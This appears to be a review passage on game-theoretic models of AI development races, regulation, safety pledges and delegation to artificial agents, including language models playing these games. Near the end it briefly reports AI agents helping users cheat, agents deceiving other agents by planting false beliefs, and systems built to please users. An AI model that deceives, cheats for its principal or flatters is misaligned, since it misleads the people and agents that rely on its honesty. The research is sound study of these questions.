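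Han, Pereira and Lenaerts explained the model to a general audience in *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an article published in The Conversation in March 2021. They called short races "AI sprints" and long ones "AI marathons", and argued that sprints need regulation most urgently. They also wrote that those who ignored safety always won quick races. In the model, this is true only below the upper boundary. By the paper's reasoning, a sprint in the innovation zone would need no regulation.

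### More competitors and unequal networks

With N developers instead of two, the upper boundary in a short race moves to

p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

A safe developer now gets a share of the prize only if all N are safe, while a single unsafe developer among safe rivals takes the whole prize. With five developers and s = 1.5, the upper boundary rises from 0.78 to 0.94. The lower boundary stays at 0.33, so the dilemma zone expands into the compliance zone. This may be the paper's most useful result for policy, since it suggests that a race among many developers needs regulation even at risks high enough to deter two competitors from unsafe development.

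The model so far assumes that any developer may compete with any other. Cimpeanu, Santos, Pereira, Lenaerts and Han dropped that assumption in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2022). They placed developers on the networks from Lenaerts's earlier research on cooperation and let them race against their neighbours, keeping only the always-safe and always-unsafe strategies.

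On a square lattice, where everyone has the same number of rivals, the results barely differed from those without a network. On scale-free networks, where a few developers have many more rivals than the rest, unsafe work became much rarer in both short and long races. The effect was stronger when a developer's rivals also tended to compete with one another. Cimpeanu and his co-authors suggest that inequality between firms could reduce the need for regulation, and that regulators might influence a whole industry by concentrating on a few well-connected developers.

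The second suggestion is attractive because it would be cheap, but both suggestions rely on the doubtful assumption, shared with the earlier network models, that players copy high earners. The simulations also do not show that real AI companies compete in a network of this shape.

### Objections and replies

The policy conclusions depend on what counts as welfare. Han and colleagues measure only the average payoff of the developers. Their main text mentions possible harm to "society as a whole" and refers to the supporting information, but the extension there only makes safe developers lose part of their income when an unsafe rival has a disaster. It leaves the short-race boundaries unchanged, because a safe developer that has lost the race has little income left to lose. In long races it makes unsafe work more common, and Han and colleagues count this as an improvement because the developers'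 average payoff rises.

Harm to the public could change the conclusion. In the innovation-zone example, with a risk of 0.2, two unsafe developers together gain about 20 per round over two safe ones. If a disaster also harmed the public by more than about 102 per round, the expected loss would outweigh that gain. This is only two thirds of the 153 that the pair would earn if all went well, so the harm would not have to be catastrophic. The calculation also omits benefits to the public, such as earlier medical advances, which would count in favour of speed. Without estimates of both the public harms and benefits, the model cannot show that society gains from unsafe work in the innovation zone.

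The researchers also did not estimate the parameters from data. They reply that suitable data do not exist, and that the effects of a technology are hard to predict until it is in wide use. This is a fair defence of building a model, but the lack of data limits how a regulator can use it. At s = 1.5 the dilemma zone covers risks from 0.33 to 0.78, while at s = 3 it covers 0.67 to 0.89. A race with a disaster risk of 0.5 would need regulation in the first case and none in the second. So the regulator would have to know both the risk and the gain in speed before the technology exists.

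Another doubt concerns how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had about 340 people play a race in pairs for a prize of 100. Races lasted nine rounds on average. A player who won or tied could still lose everything, and the probability of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Lenaerts was not an author, but Elias Fernández Domingos works in both of his Brussels groups.

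An evolutionary model of this game with standard settings predicts unsafe choices 98 per cent of the time at the 60 per cent maximum and 2 per cent at the 90 per cent maximum. The experiment found no significant difference between the two. Participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their rival had made one, and tended to take more risks when they were behind. These patterns come from exploratory analyses done after the preregistered hypotheses had failed, so they need confirmation. The model fitted the data better when imitation was weak and players often tried strategies at random. Those conditions blur the sharp boundaries between zones. The 2020 model did not include the best strategy at the 60 per cent maximum, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival.

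Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race can undermine cooperation on responsible development. A paper about "AI supremacy" could add to such talk. Han and colleagues accept that rhetoric and framing might strongly influence a race, but they left the matter to later models. Their popular article avoids one common simplification by stressing that there are hundreds of AI races with different goals.

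They acknowledge other gaps. The model keeps W fixed, but unsafe work that comes to light could slow the whole field by damaging public trust. General AI might also require the results of several races, each with its own length. They present the model as a baseline for extensions that address these gaps.

### Language models as players

Researchers have since replaced the simulated developers with language models. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the race from the human experiment. Han and Fernández Domingos worked on the study, but Lenaerts did not. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe work 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The researchers identified eleven patterns of play. The human participants showed all of them,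 while most of the models kept to a few, and about half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences of moves fitted none of the eleven.

Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but could work out the next state of the race in only 22 per cent of cases. A plausible sequence of moves therefore does not prove that a model has followed the game. The result does not carry over to the larger models, but it is a reason for caution about two earlier papers, from March and April 2025, in which language models play out the regulation of AI. The same eighteen researchers wrote both papers, including Han and Fernández Domingos but not Lenaerts. Fernando P. Santos of Amsterdam, another of the eighteen, is not Lenaerts's long-standing collaborator Francisco C. Santos.

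These games are about trust in regulation, and developers no longer race each other. A user decides whether to adopt an AI system, a developer whether to make it safe, and a regulator whether to enforce the rules. With the values used in the April paper, the developer earns 4 if the user adopts its system. Making the system safe costs 0.5, and a strict regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5. A safe system therefore earns the developer more than an unsafe one only under a strict regulator (3.5 against 2.5). But strictness costs the regulator money, and if users adopt the system regardless, the regulator may do better by not enforcing the rules. Conditional trust, where users adopt only if the regulator has a good reputation, gives regulators a reason to be strict.

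Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, asked where users would learn about that reputation, and added the media as a fourth player. In their evolutionary model, accurate reporting on developers could replace formal regulation, because users rejected unsafe products and developers responded. When journalists were barely rewarded for accuracy or penalised for errors, accurate reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. The team also ran the game with GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

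In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) used the same two language models for the three-player game. In single games, conditional trust made GPT-4o's agents more trusting and more compliant, as the theory predicts when regulation is cheap. With Mistral Large, it led users to stop trusting, developers to become unsafe and regulators to become lax. Over ten rounds, cooperation by GPT-4o's developers and regulators declined, while Mistral Large's fell at first and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that training data may explain the differences. They compare choosing a language model to choosing which population to recruit for an experiment with people.

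## Sanctions, safety pledges and delegation to AI

A regulator who follows the race model needs to know which zone a race is in. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts looked for rules that would work without this knowledge. They first let developers punish or reward one another, then sign pledges with a penalty for cheating. Lenaerts's group in Brussels also ran experiments on another kind of commitment, in which people hand their decisions to a program and cannot take them back during the game.

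### Punishing unsafe work and rewarding safe work

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) added two types of developer to the short race, both of which always work safely. Punishers slow down a rival that has just worked unsafely, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. Rewarders speed up a rival that has just worked safely, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action takes effort, so it also slows the developer that takes it. The incentives act on speed because speed matters most in a short race.

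In the earlier examples, safe developers work at speed 1 and unsafe ones at 1.5. If a punisher gives up 0.3 of its own speed to cut its rival's by 1, then after the first round the punisher works at 0.7 and the unsafe developer at 0.5. The punisher wins in about 142 rounds, so the prize of 10,000 is worth about 70 per round to it, while the unsafe developer gets almost nothing. Punishers earn 51 each when they race one another, and two unsafe developers earn at most about 77 each, even if unsafe work carries no risk. Punishers are therefore risk-dominant over unsafe developers at every level of risk.

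This is welcome in the dilemma zone but harmful in the innovation zone, where efficient punishment pushes part of the population towards safe work that earns less. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Punishers do not take over permanently, because safe developers who never punish earn just as much once everyone is safe, and unsafe developers can then exploit them.

Punishment can reduce unsafe work even when it slows the punisher as much as the unsafe developer. If each loses 0.75 in speed, the unsafe developer still wins the race, but the race lasts about 132 rounds instead of 67. Punishers then do better than unsafe developers at risks above 0.67, whereas safe developers who do not punish need a risk above 0.78. Like the innovation zone, this result holds only if finishing late is itself a disadvantage.

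Rewards follow a different rule. If a rewarder gives up speed s_α to add s_β to its rival's speed, rewarders beat unsafe developers when

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

A reward helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. In one of the paper's examples, the giver loses 1.5 (s_α) and the recipient gains 3 (s_β), which lowers the boundary from 0.78 to 0.44. This reward is very generous, because two developers who reward each other would work at speed 2.5, faster than an unsafe developer.

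Rewarders soon disappear, because developers who work safely and accept rewards without giving any do better. In the innovation zone, unsafe developers then displace these free-riders, so rewards do not suppress useful risk-taking. In the dilemma zone, rewards generally reduce unsafe work less than punishment does, except when a reward slows the giver a lot but speeds up the recipient far more.

Han and his co-authors recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. Counting harm to the public would weaken the case for leaving unsafe work alone, as it would in the original race model.

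### Pledges that bind

Punishment does harm in the innovation zone because it applies to every unsafe developer. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) restricted punishment to developers who had promised to be safe. Before a race, two developers can each offer to sign a pledge to work safely in every round. Signing reduces a developer's payoff, and the pledge takes effect only if both sign. A signatory that then works unsafely can be slowed down as a penalty, while a developer that never signed is not penalised for unsafe work. The model has five types of developer.

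| Type | Signs? | If both have signed | If there is no pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Works safely and punishes cheats | Works unsafely |
| Passive signatory | Yes | Works safely but never punishes | Works unsafely |
| Cheat | Yes | Works unsafely | Works unsafely |
| Honest non-signer | No | – | Works unsafely |
| Safe non-signer | No | – | Works safely |

The honest non-signers prevent over-regulation. Enforcers work unsafely against anyone who has not signed, so when an enforcer meets an honest non-signer, both are unsafe. An honest non-signer therefore earns the unsafe-pair payoff against enforcers and other honest non-signers alike. Enforcers earn that same payoff against honest non-signers but the safe-pair payoff against each other, so which type prevails depends only on which payoff is higher. With the earlier payoffs, safe pairs do better at a risk of 0.6, so signing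 spreads, and unsafe pairs do better at 0.2, so refusing spreads. If the cost of signing is ignored, signing starts to spread exactly where safe work becomes better for both developers.

This can happen without a regulator measuring the risk, but only if developers learn from payoffs that already include disasters. That assumption is reasonable for frequent, limited failures, but developers would learn too late from a disaster that is rare or can happen only once.

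The scheme also needs a penalty, since otherwise cheats would sign the pledge, break it and outrun the signatories who keep it. In the version with peer punishment, enforcers slow themselves down to slow the cheat. Han and colleagues tested two settings, in which the enforcer gives up either 0.3 or 1 in speed to take 1 from the cheat. In the institutional version, an outside body such as the European Union or the United Nations slows the cheat, so no signatory has to act as an enforcer and lose speed.

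Han and colleagues report that, with peer punishment, honest non-signers prevail in the innovation zone, enforcers in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe non-signers at higher risks, including the whole compliance zone. Some cheats survive when punishment is expensive. The researchers compare this with a system that punishes all unsafe developers, whether or not they have promised anything. Under that system, cheap punishment suppresses risk-taking in much of the innovation zone, and expensive punishment leaves a large part of the dilemma zone unsafe. Institutional punishment gives similar results, though halving the penalty for cheats makes it less effective in the dilemma zone.

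Developers can choose whether to make a pledge, but it is enforced once made. Codes of conduct, professional guidelines and other forms of soft law are usually not enforced. A company's own safety policy would not count as a commitment in this model, because the company can rewrite it when competition becomes fiercer. Han and his co-authors expect that the enforcing body would have to be international, because the competitors are. They leave pledges among more than two developers to later work.

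### The collective-risk dilemma

To study commitment among people, Lenaerts and his colleagues used the collective-risk dilemma, a game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 to represent problems such as climate change. Six players each start with 40 units of money, and in each of ten rounds they can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reaches 120 by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90 per cent chance that everyone loses everything.

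If every player gives 2 units per round, the group reaches the target and each player keeps 20. If nobody gives anything, each has a one-in-ten chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average, so the group does better by contributing. But a player who gives nothing while the other five give 24 each keeps all 40, so players are tempted to wait and see whether others will make up the difference. Players who feel exploited may stop giving, and then the group misses the target.

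An artificial delegate, a program that plays on someone's behalf, might prevent this. It commits its owner without a signed agreement, because the owner has to choose a strategy before seeing what anyone else does and cannot abandon it in anger halfway through.

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues tested this idea at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, mostly with students, in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022). In one treatment, 90 participants chose among five ready-made delegates. Three each always gave a fixed amount (0, 2 or 4). One gave only when the others had given enough in the previous round, and one gave only when they had not given too much. In another treatment, 48 participants configured their own delegate by setting its first contribution, a threshold, and its response when the others' total was above, at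 or below that threshold. Another 48 people played in mixed groups with programs taken from successful groups. The researchers compared these results with an earlier experiment in which 72 people had played without delegates.

| Players | Number of groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 67% |
| Six ready-made delegates | 15 | 87% |
| Six delegates configured by their owners | 8 | 88% |
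| Three people and three programs | 16 | 69% |

Participants rarely chose selfish delegates. Among those who configured their own, 31 per cent made one that always gave 2, 41 per cent made one that compensated when others gave too little, and 8 per cent made one that never gave.

Delegates reached the target in 20 of 23 groups and people in 8 of 12, but this difference is uncertain. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The pandemic stopped the researchers from running more sessions.

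Earnings were also more unequal when people delegated than when they played for themselves, and most participants said they would rather make their own decisions next time. Those who had configured a delegate were somewhat more willing to use one again. In mixed groups that failed, 12 of the 15 people thought humans had contributed more than the programs, although the programs had contributed very slightly more.

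### Accurate but imprecise

The larger follow-up, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), gave a less favourable result. The researchers recruited 460 people online and put them in 115 groups of four. The target was 80 units, so a fair share was still 2 per round. They lowered the risk of losing everything to 50 per cent. This made giving up a sensible option, because a player who gives nothing in a failing group keeps 20 units on average, the same as a fair contributor in a successful group.

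Some groups played directly and others through delegates. In both conditions, some players could give 0, 2 or 4 per round and others any whole number from 0 to 4. To program a delegate, participants chose its first contribution and its response to each level of giving by the others. They also chose a total at which it would switch to a second set of responses. After the game, the researchers surprised everyone by asking them to play again with the same group. Participants who used delegates could see how the others had programmed theirs and change their own.

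In the first game, 42 of 71 delegating groups reached the target, compared with 37 of 44 groups that played directly. The gap came mainly from groups whose players had five options. Among these, 91 per cent of the groups that played directly succeeded in both games, compared with about half of the delegating groups. When players had three options, success rates did not differ significantly.

The lack of precision named in the title explains how this could happen without selfishness. If one group pays in 60 and another pays in 100, they average the target of 80, but the first group misses it and the second wastes 20. Delegating groups often averaged close to the target but varied widely around it. With three options, they paid in 92 on average in the first game and 80 in the second. People who played directly could watch the account and adjust, and many gave a lot early and less later. A delegate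 could react only in the ways its owner had foreseen.

Delegation made people give in more of the rounds, whatever their options, but it raised the total contribution only for players with three options. Participants whose delegates had failed gave more in the second game, while groups that had failed when playing directly tended to give less. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who delegate see a low contribution as a programming mistake rather than a betrayal. This is plausible, especially as participants could inspect one another's programs, but the comparison includes only seven groups that failed when playing directly.

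The researchers list several possible reasons for the difference from 2022, including smaller groups, a lower risk and, for some players, finer choices. In both experiments, delegation made earnings more unequal. Together, the experiments support the idea that a delegate keeps its owner committed, but not the general claim that groups succeed more often when they delegate.

*Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) presents an evolutionary model of the six-player game. In the model, delegating beats playing directly when the chance of a mistake is below about 16 per cent for people who program a delegate, or 45 per cent for people who pick a ready-made one. The model assumes that direct players and delegators have the same chance of error, which no experiment has yet tested.

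### From simple programs to current AI agents

The delegates in these experiments were short lists of rules that could not talk, form plans or take new instructions during the game. Current AI agents can do all of this. That might fix the lack of precision, since an agent that watches the account could top it up in the last round. But the same flexibility could undo the commitment, because an owner who can tell an agent to stop contributing halfway through has the same temptation as someone playing directly.

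Language models also add the problem of dishonesty, which a contribution table does not have. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Han, Leibo, Lenaerts and colleagues discuss experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues in which delegation to AI made dishonest behaviour more likely. People preferred to let an agent cheat for them when they did not have to ask for it outright. Han and colleagues expect such behaviour to increase as more people use AI delegates, because developers currently design these systems to please the user. They also cite work in which agents based on language models gained an advantage by giving other agents false beliefs.

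Cooperative agents may invite exploitation. In several experiments that the paper reviews, people cooperated less with machines than with other people, and some thought it acceptable to take advantage of them. Similarly, in an earlier evolutionary model by Lenaerts, Terrucha and others, players who could adapt became less cooperative when the programs around them were cooperative enough. Most models also treat agents as independent, whereas one company may own many of them and have them act together.

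The observations about people probably carry over to current agents better than the success rates do, because reluctance to give up control and readiness to blame machines do not depend on how the delegate works inside. Experiments with fixed rules cannot settle whether a group of current agents would reach the target.

### Lenaerts's public views

Commenting on the 2025 experiment in a VUB announcement, Lenaerts said, "Artificial agents certainly have potential, but they are not a magical solution." He called it a "dangerous illusion" to think that people can hand everything over to technology without any effort. In his view, delegation works only if people keep thinking about how they design and configure their delegates, and they remain responsible for both the decisions and the systems that make them.

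His warnings fit the results well, but he described the benefits more broadly than the data support. He said that contributions tend to be greater when people let "a configurable AI" decide, but total contributions rose only among players with three options, and the AI was a table of responses that the participants had filled in.

Lenaerts wrote the 2026 social-physics paper with six co-authors, including Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. They call for more research on delegation, with models that experiments can test and that allow for irrational behaviour. They criticise existing models of AI development, including the race model, for concentrating on contests with a single winner. They point out that open and commercial AI models already exist side by side and that rival laboratories can share safety tests. They also want models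 of AI development to include users, whose trust could speed up a race and whose reaction to a public scandal could slow it down.

The seven researchers keep a premise from the 2019 research agenda, that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. The case for leaving honest non-signers alone depends heavily on this premise, because developers can be left to take risks that mainly endanger themselves, but not risks that endanger everybody.
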